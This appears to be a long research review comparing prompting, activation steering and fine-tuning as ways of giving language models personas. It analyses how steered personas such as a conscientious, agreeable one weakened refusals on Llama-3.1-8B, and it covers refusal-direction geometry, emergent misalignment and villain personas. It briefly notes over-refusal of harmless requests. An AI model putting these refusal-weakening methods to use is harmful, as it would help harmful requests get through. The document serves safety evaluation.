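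The concepts aren't personas, and the instructions told the model to mention them even where they didn't fit the question, so the task itself caused some loss of relevance. A persona trait such as a warm tone, by contrast, can fit almost any reply. The comparison between methods is still informative because every method faced the same kind of task.

Methods that ranked well on the other side effects often ranked no better, and sometimes worse, on over-refusal (wrongly refusing harmless requests). The shop would have to measure over-refusal separately, since an assistant that writes fluently and scores well on general knowledge might still refuse to discuss a glass table.

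Steering also reduced relevance more in other languages than in English. With the fixed vector on Gemma-2-9B, the loss grew from 0.38 in English to an average of 0.67 in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, while the concept was expressed at least as strongly. With the written prompt, the loss rose only from 0.04 to 0.08. If the shop builds and tests its warmth vector in English, its Italian customers may get replies that are just as warm but less relevant.

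## Does a persona that is safe under one method stay safe under another?

Suppose the furniture shop tests its assistant with the persona in the system prompt, gets good results, and later switches to a steering vector for the same persona. Whether the earlier results still apply seems to depend on the model. In *Persona Non Grata*, the most direct comparison of prompting and steering, Li and colleagues tested a persona much like the shop's. With that persona, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 3.7% of harmful requests when prompted and 81.8% when steered. Gemma-3-27B gave unsafe answers to about 12% with either method.

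The researchers imposed each persona with a system prompt alone, with a system prompt plus example exchanges, and with steering at α = 1. They did not test fine-tuning, so the paper's "tri-method" comparison covers two kinds of prompting and one kind of steering.

Ten of the 25 personas changed a single Big Five trait, and ten combined several. Of four more, one was manipulative, one narcissistic, one psychopathic and one a mixture of these. The last, with every trait at average, served as a neutral baseline. The harmful requests covered eight areas and came mostly from public benchmarks such as HarmBench. The researchers sent each request as a single message. They ran the full test on four standard models and a smaller version on two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

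### Average rates on four models

The table gives attack success rates (ASRs). The last three columns are averages over the 24 personas other than the neutral one.

| Model | Neutral system prompt | Persona in system prompt | Persona prompt plus examples | Steered persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
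| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Steering was by far the most dangerous method on Llama, and a system prompt was the most dangerous on the other three models. Testing Llama only with prompts, or Gemma only with steering, would have missed most of the danger.

The method also changed which subject areas were risky. Violence was the second-safest of the eight areas when the researchers prompted Llama, with an average ASR of 12.8%, but the second most dangerous when they steered it, at 77.4%.

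Steering may have had very little effect on Gemma and the larger Qwen model, so their results may not show the robustness to steering that Li and colleagues suggest. Gemma's average rate of unsafe replies under steering is almost identical to its rate with the neutral prompt, and its 24 steered personas all scored between 9.5% and 11.7%. With about 400 replies per persona, that is 38 to 47 unsafe replies, a range that chance alone could produce. Joad and colleagues used a coefficient of 100 on an older Gemma model, so α = 1 may be too weak to test this one.

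Some evidence suggests that the larger Qwen model is also vulnerable to steering. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares a copy of Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on insecure code with the original model under steering. In hand-picked examples, the fine-tuned copy refused a harmful request and the steered model gave a harmful answer. These examples don't give a rate, and the vector didn't represent a personality trait, but they show that a low ASR with one set of vectors doesn't rule out a high ASR with another.

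Adding five harmless example exchanges to the prompt cut Gemma's average from 31.6% to 2.8%, but Qwen3.5-9B's only from 25.2% to 22.5%. A developer who tests Gemma with the examples and then removes them to shorten the prompt could therefore get a much less safe assistant, even with the same persona description.

Part of that protection seems to come from the examples themselves rather than the personality they show. With the neutral persona, adding examples lowered ASR from 3.3% to 0.5% on Llama and from 10.7% to 1.2% on Gemma. A control on Llama with five neutral examples and no persona description had an ASR of 2.8%, slightly below the 3.3% baseline.

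That control gave inconsistent results, though. Li and colleagues ran it once for each of the 25 personas, and the results should have been nearly identical because none of the runs was supposed to contain a persona. ASR was 0.6% in the run labelled conscientious and agreeable, but 9.1% in the one labelled careless. They suggest that even neutral examples carry signals related to personality, but it seems at least as likely that some persona-specific text remained in the prompts.

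### The careful persona and the careless one

The conscientious and agreeable persona's system prompt describes someone organized, thorough, efficient, sympathetic, kind and warm. On Llama, its attack success rate (ASR) was 3.7% with that prompt, 0.3% with examples added and 81.8% with steering, the highest of any steered persona. The careless persona had the highest ASR when prompted, 41.4%, but one of the lowest when steered, 29.5%.

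One test question was how to plagiarize without getting caught. The careful persona declined under prompting, but under steering it replied that "plagiarism is a vital aspect of academic and professional work" and began a numbered list of strategies. The careless persona offered some tips under prompting, after questioning why anyone would want to plagiarize, but refused in a single sentence under steering.

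The careful persona's ASR rose in all eight areas, from 0–14% with prompting to between 54% (manipulation) and 100% (violence) with steering. The increase is far too large to be chance, and it persisted on Llama when the researchers checked that steering and prompting expressed the personas about equally strongly.

The ten single-trait personas show what happened more clearly than the headline pair does. These are their ASRs on Llama.

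| Trait | Prompted, high | Prompted, low | Steered, high | Steered, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 10.5% | 10.8% | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | 5.4% | 41.4% | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | 5.6% | 20.9% | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | 2.7% | 11.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | 31.3% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 62.5% |

For conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, the end of the scale that was safer under prompting was more dangerous under activation steering. For example, an anxious persona was much less safe than a calm one under prompting, but much safer under steering. Extraversion didn't reverse. For openness, the two ends were equally safe under prompting but 40 points apart under steering.

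All ten steered personas also had a higher ASR than the model with no persona, including the pairs that push the activations in exactly opposite directions. Adding the conscientiousness vector gave 77.2% and subtracting it gave 29.5%, compared with 3.8% for the neutral persona in the same test. Much of the increase may therefore come from disturbing the activations in any direction, with the trait affecting how much further the ASR rises. Li and colleagues don't describe a random-vector control, which would separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the disturbance.

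### Does the ranking of personas reverse?

Li and colleagues describe the result on Llama as an inversion of the personas' safety ranking. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between the prompted and steered rankings of all 24 personas was −0.37, on a scale from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed order). If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 7% of the time (p = 0.074), which misses the usual 5% threshold. A second test, which used the rates instead of their order, gave a correlation of −0.49 (p = 0.015).

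The reversal is weaker than the careful and careless pair suggests. ASR rose under steering for 22 of the 24 personas and fell only for the careless and anxious ones. Without those two, ρ calculated from the published rates is about −0.21. Several personas were dangerous under both methods. One that combines carelessness with anxiety had an ASR of 39.2% when prompted and 73.8% when steered. The prompted score is a poor guide to safety under steering, so a developer using Llama can't safely assume that a persona with a bad prompted score will be safe as a vector, or that one with a good score will be dangerous.

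On Gemma, ρ was +0.24 (p = 0.261), so there was no sign of a reversal. This is weak evidence either way, because Gemma's steered personas scored so similarly that their order is mostly noise.

The next table follows the headline pair across the four standard models. Each cell gives the prompted ASR, then the steered one.

| Model | Conscientious and agreeable | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% → 81.8% | 41.4% → 29.5% |
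| Gemma-3-27B | 12.3% → 11.5% | 42.0% → 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.5% → 23.5% | 35.2% → 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.8% → 1.5% | 47.0% → 4.0% |

Qwen3.5-9B shows a milder version of Llama's pattern. The careful persona became about three times as dangerous under steering, and the careless one became much safer. The only other persona that became more dangerous was a competitive achiever who is conscientious, outgoing and disagreeable. Its attack success rate rose from 10.0% to 44.5%.

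Neither of the careful persona's traits caused the increase on its own. Steering Qwen3.5-9B towards conscientiousness alone gave an ASR of 3.5%, and agreeableness alone gave 8.0%, but the two together gave 23.5%. Testing each vector only on its own would have missed the problem. On the larger Qwen model, the same combination had the lowest ASR of any steered persona, so results don't carry over reliably even between two sizes of one model.

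### What carries over from one model to another?

The ranking of prompted personas from safest to most dangerous was much more stable across the four models, with pairwise ρ between 0.71 (Llama and Gemma) and 0.96 (the two Qwen models). The careless persona was the most dangerous single-trait persona on Llama and Gemma, and one of the two most dangerous on both Qwen models. Testing prompted personas on one model therefore gives a fair idea of which ones are likely to be dangerous on another, but not of how high their rates will be.

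One of the exceptions, the "calm authority" persona, matters to the shop. Like the careful persona, it is high in conscientiousness and agreeableness, and it is also low in neuroticism. These were its prompted ASRs.

| Model | Conscientious and agreeable | The same, plus calm | Calm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12.3% | 47.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.5% | 37.2% | 5.0% |
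| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.8% | 43.5% | 6.0% |

Calmness was fairly harmless by itself, but adding it to the careful persona roughly quadrupled ASR on Llama and Gemma and raised it even more on the Qwen models. The paper doesn't explain why. These results are a reason to rerun the safety test even after a change that may seem minor, such as a shop adding "calm and relaxed" to the description of an assistant whose persona had tested as safe.

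Wording probably explains some of the differences between prompted personas. The manipulative and narcissistic personas have identical trait settings but different prompts and examples. When prompted, the narcissist was more dangerous than the manipulator on Llama (35.0% against 23.5%) but less dangerous on Gemma (39.9% against 51.3%). When steered, the two scored the same on every model because they receive the same vector. The results of prompting thus depend on the exact description of the persona, unlike those of steering with trait vectors, and two developers who prompt for the same traits in different words may get different results.

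It's less clear whether persona rankings under steering carry over from one model to another. The paper's main text says they diverge, but its summary of statistical tests reports ρ = 0.70 between Llama and Gemma and labels the rankings "preserved". The published rates for the 24 personas give a correlation of only about 0.24, which supports the main text. The 0.70 may come from a different set of results or be a mistake.

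### Models that reason before they answer

A model that reasons before answering might detect harmful requests whatever persona it has. To test this, the researchers gave ten of the personas to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, with 20 requests in each area. They raised the steering coefficient to 4 for these models.

| Model | Persona in system prompt | Persona prompt plus examples | Steered persona |
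|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.5% | 14.3% | 22.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 23.3% | 7.3% | 9.3% |

Reasoning didn't prevent harmful answers. With a persona in the system prompt, both reasoning models did slightly worse than Llama-3.1-8B, although their test was smaller and used fewer personas.

When steered on DeepSeek, the careful persona again had the highest ASR, at 60.0%, compared with about 6% when prompted. The mixture of manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic traits scored 25.6%, and the careless persona 9.4%. On QwQ, all the steered personas scored about the same.

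DeepSeek's average doesn't show how unusual the careful persona was. The other eight non-neutral personas averaged about 17%, while the neutral one scored 28.8%. Li and colleagues take the neutral score as a sign that the higher coefficient itself makes the model less safe. But by their formula, the neutral persona's five average traits give no vector to add, so a coefficient of 4 should change nothing. If 28.8% is the model's rate without steering, then steering made DeepSeek safer on average, and the careful persona was a large exception.

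A smaller check at α = 1, with 80 replies per persona, gave the same order, 51.2% for the careful persona and 33.8% for the careless one. So the higher coefficient doesn't seem to have caused the effect.

Longer reasoning did not make the models safer. DeepSeek wrote considerably more than QwQ before answering, yet the two were similarly safe when prompted. The researchers also searched the reasoning for particular phrases and found that QwQ more often referred to rules or reversed a decision to comply, even when steered. They call this analysis exploratory because a phrase search can't establish what made the model refuse.

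### Earlier evidence from personas of the user

The idea that prompting and steering can affect safety differently predates this work. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on Llama 2 13B, but it changed the model's assumptions about the user instead of the model's own character. The model was led to treat the user as altruistic, selfish, law-abiding or power-hungry.

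Llama 2 refused the original AdvBench requests, so the researchers had another language model rewrite them to sound less obviously harmful. Llama 2 answered or showed willingness to answer 39% of the time on 100 of the rewritten requests. To prompt a persona, the researchers put about 100 first-person statements, such as "I value intellectual integrity," before the request. To steer Llama 2 toward a persona, they built a vector from yes-or-no questions about the same statements.

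The model usually answered less often when the prompt described an unpleasant user, but describing a pleasant one rarely made it answer more often, and only "curious" had a clear effect. The researchers suspect that the model distrusts people who praise themselves. Prompted personas also made it refuse the few requests that rewriting had made harmless.

Steering had larger effects in both directions and mostly did not change responses to harmless requests. Subtracting the "selfish" vector raised the response rate from 39% to 52%, a larger increase than steering directly against refusal produced. When the researchers translated the steered activations into text, the model described the user's motives more charitably. For example, it explained one request for misinformation as a thought experiment.

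The researchers picked the layer that worked best across the experiments, which probably makes steering look slightly more effective than it is, and Llama 2 is now an old model. Adding a vector for a kind user should have the same effect as subtracting one for an unkind user, but the effects differed. The vectors evidently captured something about how the questions were phrased as well as the trait, which could also happen with other vectors built this way.

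### Comparisons that include fine-tuning

In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) imposed high levels of the Big Five traits by prompting, LoRA fine-tuning and steering. They measured how strongly the trait showed, two kinds of general ability, and social bias on BBQ, a set of questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. They sent no harmful requests.

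Only Gemma-2-2B, a very small model, was tested with all three methods. The table shows the changes for the shop's two traits. Trait scores run from 0 to 1. A positive change in bias means more stereotyping, and a negative change means a shift against the stereotype.

| Trait | Method | Trait score | General knowledge (points) | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Prompting | +0.50 | −7 | −0.3 |
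| | Fine-tuning | +0.97 | −13 | −6.0 |
| | Steering | +0.44 | −45 | −29.7 |
| Conscientiousness | Prompting | +0.81 | −7 | −1.1 |
| | Fine-tuning | +0.78 | +1 | −12.4 |
| | Steering | +0.29 | −43 | +22.1 |

For conscientiousness, prompting barely changed bias, while fine-tuning and steering moved it in opposite directions. This looks like the reversal that Li and colleagues found, but the steered results are hard to trust. The general-knowledge test, MMLU, offers four options per question, so guessing should score about 25%. A fall of 43 to 45 points would take any model that started below about 68% under that level. The steered model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many questions.

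The results for Llama-3-8B are more informative, although they cover only prompting and fine-tuning. General knowledge fell by at most 4 points with either method. Prompting the model to be agreeable lowered its bias score by 2.4, while fine-tuning it to be agreeable raised the score by 16.4, towards more stereotyping. But fine-tuning also raised the model's agreeableness score much more than prompting did (0.95 compared with 0.32), so the extra bias could come from the stronger persona rather than the method.

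Bas and Novak also list fine-tuning among their methods, but they report results only for prompting and steering. They didn't test harmful requests either, and their scoring excluded refusals. They did test harmful traits such as deception and sycophancy, which steering brought out about as strongly as prompting on average (71.3 against 69.4 on a 100-point scale). The gap was much larger for some traits, such as hallucination, where steering raised scores by over 60 points more than prompting did.

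That strength came with lower-quality replies. Across all 50 behaviours, steered replies scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted ones scored around 80 and 88. A judge that checks for unsafe content could easily misclassify replies this far off topic.

### Has anyone compared all three methods?

No published study appears to measure refusals or ASR for the same personas under prompting, fine-tuning and steering. The closest ones each lack something.

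| Study | What the researchers imposed | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Big Five personas | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | Personas of the user | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Handa and colleagues | Big Five traits | Yes | Yes | One model | No |
| Bas and Novak | 50 behaviours | Yes | No results | Yes | No |
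| Tang and colleagues | Sycophancy and hallucination | No | Yes | Yes | Not for ordinary steering |
| Yang and colleagues | Single concepts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yang and colleagues' SteerScope tests cover all three methods and include ASR, but they impose concepts, not characters.

Results from separate studies can't be combined to answer this question, because the fine-tuning experiments used different personas, requests and judges. Refusals generally fell most in the models that Zhao and colleagues trained to play villains, which suggests that fine-tuned personas may rank in the same order of safety as prompted ones. But neither Zhao and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained the warm models, steered their personas or tested the combination of conscientiousness and agreeableness that went wrong on Llama.

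The shop can look up its persona's effect on Llama-3.1-8B under prompting and activation steering, but there is no comparable figure for fine-tuning.

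## Why do the methods give different results?

On Llama-3.1-8B, the conscientious and agreeable persona had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.7% under prompting and 81.8% under activation steering. The gap may arise because a prompt carries meaning that a trait vector lacks, because the vector points against the model's refusal direction, or because steering disturbs the model more than prompting does. Li and colleagues' appendices contain enough data to test all three explanations.

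### What a prompt adds to the traits

The manipulative and narcissistic personas have the same trait settings (careless, outgoing, disagreeable and calm), so they show how much a prompt can add to those settings. The narcissist's system prompt names narcissism and then lists 12 adjectives, including "careless", "assertive" and "harsh". The manipulator's prompt names Machiavellianism instead. If it follows the same template, the two prompts differ only in that name.

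As described earlier, the narcissist was the more dangerous of the two when prompted on Llama and the less dangerous on Gemma-3-27B. The 11.5-point gap on Llama is too large to be chance with about 400 requests, and Qwen3.5-9B had a similar gap (41.7% against 32.0%). So something besides the five trait settings affects safety, probably what the model learned in training about people described in these terms.

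When steered, the two necessarily had the same ASR (59.8% on Llama), because they receive the same vector.

Besides traits, the furniture shop's prompt also names a job, "support assistant", which has its own norms. Someone "thorough, reliable and kind" would probably decline to explain how to plagiarize. A vector built from pairs of sentences adds no such description. But the missing description can't be the whole explanation, because a vector with no bearing on safety should leave Llama's ASR near its usual level of about 3%, and this one raised it to 82%.

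### Does the vector point away from refusal?

Adding a vector that points against the refusal direction should make refusal less likely. Li and colleagues measured the cosine between each trait vector and the refusal direction in Llama. A negative cosine means that the high end of the trait points against refusal.

The table gives the average cosine over layers 8 to 24. The last two columns are calculated from the ASRs of the ten steered single-trait personas.

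| Trait | Cosine with refusal | ASR, high end minus low end (points) | Average ASR of the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | +47.7 | 53.4% |
| Agreeableness | −0.105 | +27.0 | 58.8% |
| Openness | −0.090 | +40.3 | 60.9% |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | −14.5 | 55.3% |
| Neuroticism | +0.079 | −53.8 | 35.6% |

Ranking the traits by the difference in safety between their two ends gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their cosine with the refusal direction. Only agreeableness and openness are out of order. Conscientiousness has the direction that points most strongly against refusal, and steering towards it was much more dangerous than steering away from it. Neuroticism is the only trait whose direction points towards refusal, and steering towards its anxious end was much safer than steering towards its calm end.

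The last column is harder to explain. If overlap with the refusal direction were all that mattered, one end of each trait would raise ASR and the other would leave it near 3%. Instead, both ends raised it for every trait. A straight line fitted to the ten personas gives

ASR ≈ 52.8% − 172 × cosine

where the second term is in percentage points. The correlation is −0.82. For the conscientious persona, the line predicts 52.8 + 28.2 = 81.0%, close to the actual 77.2%. For a vector with no overlap with refusal, it predicts 52.8%, although the ASR without steering was 3.3%. Alignment with refusal therefore helps to rank the single-trait personas but leaves a general rise of about 50 points unexplained.

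The choice of layers also matters a little. The researchers steered only layers 8 to 15, and the correlation is weaker (−0.76) when calculated from the cosines in those layers alone. In layers 8 to 12, agreeableness points against refusal more strongly than conscientiousness does.

The account does much worse on personas that combine traits. A combined vector's overlap with the refusal direction is the sum of its parts' overlaps, so the same line gives a predicted attack success rate for each persona.

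| Steered persona | Summed cosine | Predicted ASR | Actual ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious and agreeable | −0.27 | 99% | 81.8% |
| Careless and disagreeable | +0.27 | 7% | 73.0% |
| Conscientious, agreeable and calm | −0.35 | 100% | 69.3% |
| Careless, disagreeable and anxious | +0.35 | 0% | 70.8% |
| Careless and anxious | +0.24 | 11% | 73.8% |

The first two rows are exact opposites, as are the next two, yet all four personas were dangerous. The last row fits the theory least well. The careless and anxious vectors both point towards refusal, and each alone gave one of the lowest steered ASRs (29.5% and 8.7%), but adding them together gave 73.8%. Across all 14 combined personas, the correlation between summed cosine and ASR is only about −0.08.

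Two of those 14, the calm manipulator and the psychopath, have different listed traits but identical steered ASRs on all four standard models. They may have received the same vector by mistake. Leaving them out hardly changes the correlation.

The combined personas more likely differ because their vectors are longer. The average cosine between traits on Llama is close to zero partly because positive and negative values cancel out, but conscientiousness and agreeableness have a cosine of 0.44. Their sum therefore has a length of √(2 + 2 × 0.44), or about 1.7, compared with 1 for a single trait. ASRs ranged from 8.7% to 81.0% for single traits, but were at least 59.8% for 13 of the 14 combined personas. On Llama, adding a long enough vector in almost any direction may weaken refusal.

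Steering along a trait vector that points against the refusal direction doesn't necessarily cause harm either. On Qwen3.5-9B, the cosines between the five trait vectors and the refusal direction had the same signs as on Llama, but steering towards conscientiousness alone gave an attack success rate of only 3.5%. Li and colleagues present alignment with the refusal direction as a partial explanation that is specific to Llama.

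### Is steering simply stronger?

Steering isn't generally better than prompting or fine-tuning at producing the wanted behaviour, which weakens the objection to comparing the methods that steering might impose the same persona more strongly. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of controlling a model's output on two sizes of Gemma 2. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and both beat the methods that act on activations.

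Li and colleagues answered the objection with two further experiments on Llama. They first varied the steering coefficient for five personas: open, careless, anxious, conscientious-and-agreeable, and chaotic risk-taker. The last column below compares the safety rankings of the steered and prompted personas, where −1 means a complete reversal.

| Steering coefficient | Average ASR | Rank correlation with prompting |
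|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3% | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | 33.8% | −0.9 |
| 1 | 54.8% | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | 66.9% | −0.6 |
| 2 | 70.2% | −0.5 |

At a steering strength of 0.25, the five personas had a lower average attack success rate (ASR) than when they were prompted (about 21%), but their safety ranking was almost completely reversed. If steering were just a stronger version of prompting, weak steering should have ranked the personas in roughly the same order as prompting did.

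Five personas are too few to establish this, however. The researchers report p = 0.037 for the correlation of −0.9, but that value comes from an approximation that works poorly for such a small sample. Five personas can be ranked in 120 ways, and 10 of those give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so the exact p is 10/120, or 0.083.

The choice of personas also makes a reversal more likely. The five personas include the careless and anxious ones, the only two of the 24 that became safer under steering at a coefficient of 1. At that coefficient, the correlation was −0.8 for the five personas but only −0.37 for all 24.

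In the second experiment, the researchers tried to match the strength of steered and prompted personas. They gave Llama 50 everyday prompts and had Qwen2.5-14B rate each reply on the Big Five from −2 to 2, relative to a neutral assistant. They then looked for the steering coefficient that brought the steered personas closest to the prompted ones. The table shows the remaining gap for each of the three personas, where 0 would be a perfect match. The dark mixture combines manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic traits.

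| Steering coefficient | Careless | Conscientious and agreeable | Dark mixture | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Steered personas best matched prompted ones overall at a coefficient of 1, which the main experiment had already used. The steered personas in that experiment were therefore unlikely to be much stronger than the prompted ones overall. But at that coefficient the match was worst for the conscientious and agreeable persona, which matters most to the argument. That persona matched best at 0.75, and the paper gives no ASR for that coefficient.

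The paper also reports the size of each gap but not its direction, so the steered persona may have been somewhat stronger or weaker than the prompted one. Greater strength could explain part of its danger, while the result would be more striking if it was weaker.

A prompt and a steering vector could make the shop's assistant equally warm in ordinary conversation while the vector moves the model's activations much further. Li and colleagues found that steering moved Llama's activations 3 to 5 times as far as prompting did. At layer 24, the shift was more than 40 units with steering and about 10 with prompting.

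These distances may not describe the main experiment, because the researchers probably measured them with a coefficient of 4, which they used for some comparisons of activations. With a coefficient of 1, adding a vector of length 1 at eight layers can directly move the activations by at most 8, although later layers may amplify the change. A coefficient of 4 raises this limit to 32, which fits the reported distance better.

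The researchers also compared the directions of the activations. Prompts with examples and prompts without them produced similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92. The cosine similarity between prompting and steering fell below 0.2 in some later layers. They take this as evidence that prompting and steering work through different pathways.

A large enough disturbance could produce the same result. Suppose an activation has length 10, and steering adds a perpendicular vector of length 40. The cosine between the old and new activations is then 10/√(10² + 40²), or about 0.24. A low cosine can therefore reflect the length of the added vector as well as its direction.

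The safety judge, Llama Guard, may also account for some of the rise in ASR. With strong steering, the dark mixture sometimes produced incoherent text with fragments of harmful content, which Llama Guard often labelled unsafe. This probably doesn't explain the result for the conscientious and agreeable persona, because the researchers report that its unsafe replies at a coefficient of 1 were coherent and on topic.

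The two experiments make it unlikely that persona strength alone explains the difference between the methods. They don't rule out a general effect of disturbing the activations, because the study doesn't report a random-vector control.

### Did Gemma receive a weaker dose?

A mismatch in strength could also explain why Gemma appeared so robust, since its average ASR under steering barely differed from its ASR with the neutral prompt. Li and colleagues used a steering coefficient of 1 on all four standard models without adjusting it to the size of each model's activations.

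*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, an audit of steering across model families (2026), points out that activations tend to be longer in larger models. A fixed coefficient is therefore a weaker dose for them. The audit instead sets the strength as a fraction c of the activation's length:

h′ = h + c‖h‖v

Suppose a small model's activations have length 10 and a large model's have length 500. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns the small model's activations by about 5.7 degrees and the large model's by about 0.1 degrees. If the vector's length is instead set to a fraction c = 0.1 of the activations' length, the added vectors have lengths of 1 and 50, and both models' activations turn by about 5.7 degrees.

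A steered activation's angle seems to be a better measure than its length of how strongly steering expresses a concept. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), changing the length while keeping the angle fixed had little effect on task performance but a large effect on how stable the generated text was.

Besides the relative dose, the depth and spacing of the steered layers may have differed between models. Llama's steered layers ran from 25% to 47% of the way through the model, and the paper's main text gives the same range for the other models. But the formula in its appendix puts Gemma's eight steered layers between layers 20 and 42 of 62, or roughly 32% to 68% of the way through.

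The researchers raised the coefficient to 4 for the two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models so that the effects would be measurable, but not for Gemma-3-27B, which is nearly as large. Size alone doesn't reliably indicate what coefficient a model needs. In the smaller check described earlier, DeepSeek's steered ASR was already 51.2% for the conscientious and agreeable persona at a coefficient of 1.

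Li and colleagues ran the strength-matching experiment only on Llama, so researchers would have to repeat it on Gemma to test that model fairly. If Gemma stayed near 11% with a vector that made it as conscientious and agreeable as the prompt did, they could reasonably call it robust to steering. Until that test is done, a shop that uses Gemma shouldn't assume that a stronger warmth vector would be safe.

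### How prompting and steering act inside the model

Prompting and steering could in principle have the same effect. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats both as ways of changing how strongly a model believes that a concept applies. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that, if the rest of the model's state stays fixed, changing the activations of one existing token can affect an attention head in the same way as adding a token to the prompt.

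A prompt's effect varies from token to token, while an ordinary steering vector's effect stays the same. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the prompt's largest effects came at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery.

They therefore trained a form of steering to imitate a prompt. It adds

h′ = h + α λ(h) z

where z is the steering direction, α sets the overall strength and λ(h) sets the strength at each token. A small probe calculates λ from the current activation:

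λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Training sets w, b and z to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. Suppose α = 1, and w · h + b is 3 at the first token of a sentence in the shop assistant's reply and −1 at the word "delivery". The method then adds three times z at the first token and nothing at "delivery".

The table shows how strongly three models expressed evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, on a scale of 0 to 100. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted each steering method until its text was as coherent as the prompted text.

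| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Ordinary mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Prompt-mimicking, varies by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Prompt-mimicking, fixed strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Prompt-mimicking, varies by token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Varying the strength by token helped a great deal when the researchers steered one layer, but much less when they steered all of them. The training and the number of layers therefore seem to matter as much as the variation between tokens. One reason may be that later layers redistribute the effect of a fixed-strength vector. Adding an ordinary vector moved the activations at that layer further from the prompted ones than they were without steering, but they moved closer again in later layers.

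Researchers could test why steering weakens refusal by using the prompt-mimicking method to impose the conscientious and agreeable persona on Llama-3.1-8B, then sending the usual harmful requests. If ASR stayed near the prompted 3.7%, the cause would probably be the way ordinary steering pushes the activations. If it rose towards 82%, even closely imitating a prompt would not preserve the prompt's safety. Heyman and Vandeputte didn't test harmful requests, so the result is unknown.

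There is also evidence that prompts can produce a trait without moving the model's activations far along that trait's steering vector. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026), persona prompts considerably changed how empathetic Llama-3.1-8B's replies were, but its layer 15 activations often barely moved along the empathy vector. Steering changed both the replies and the activations. Mistral showed the same pattern, but the Qwen results were less clear because even steering moved its activations only slightly along the vector. A warm prompt and a warmth vector could therefore produce similar replies through different internal changes, and those changes might affect refusals differently.

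### Where does fine-tuning fit?

Fine-tuning can teach a model how a character behaves in particular situations, as a prompt can, and also leave a general shift in the activations, as a steering vector does. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text. Researchers can use that shift to work out what the training was about, including by adding it back as a steering vector.

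This suggests that a fine-tuned persona may partly resemble one that is constantly steered. But fine-tuning also changes how later layers process the shift in activations, so adding the same vector to the original model may not affect safety in the same way.

The best direct comparison of fine-tuning with prompting is *Personascope* (2026), in which Berczi, Kim and colleagues measured how deeply a model adopts a persona. They used two scores from 0 to 1:

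- Adoption depth measures whether the model identifies as the character and keeps doing so when asked to step out of the role.
- Value drift mostly measures whether the character makes the model's answers more harmful or misaligned.

Researchers made GPT-4.1 adopt the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways. In one version of fine-tuning, the persona was supposed to appear only when the prompt contained certain tags. The system prompt told the model to speak in Voldemort's voice and answer every question in character.

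| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning with tags, tags present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Full system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| "You are Lord Voldemort." alone | 0.85 | 0.18 |

All the methods in the first four rows led the model to introduce itself as Voldemort, but its answers to other questions varied greatly between methods. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the model with examples refused. The ordinary fine-tuned model suggested finding compromising material about them, and the model with the full system prompt suggested turning the public against them.

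The last two rows show how much the comparison depends on the prompt's wording. The full system prompt caused more value drift than ordinary fine-tuning, while the character's name alone caused less than half as much. The instruction to stay in character seems to make the model answer according to Voldemort's values, whereas the name mainly changes how the model describes itself. A claim that prompting is more or less dangerous than fine-tuning therefore means little unless it specifies the exact prompt and training data.

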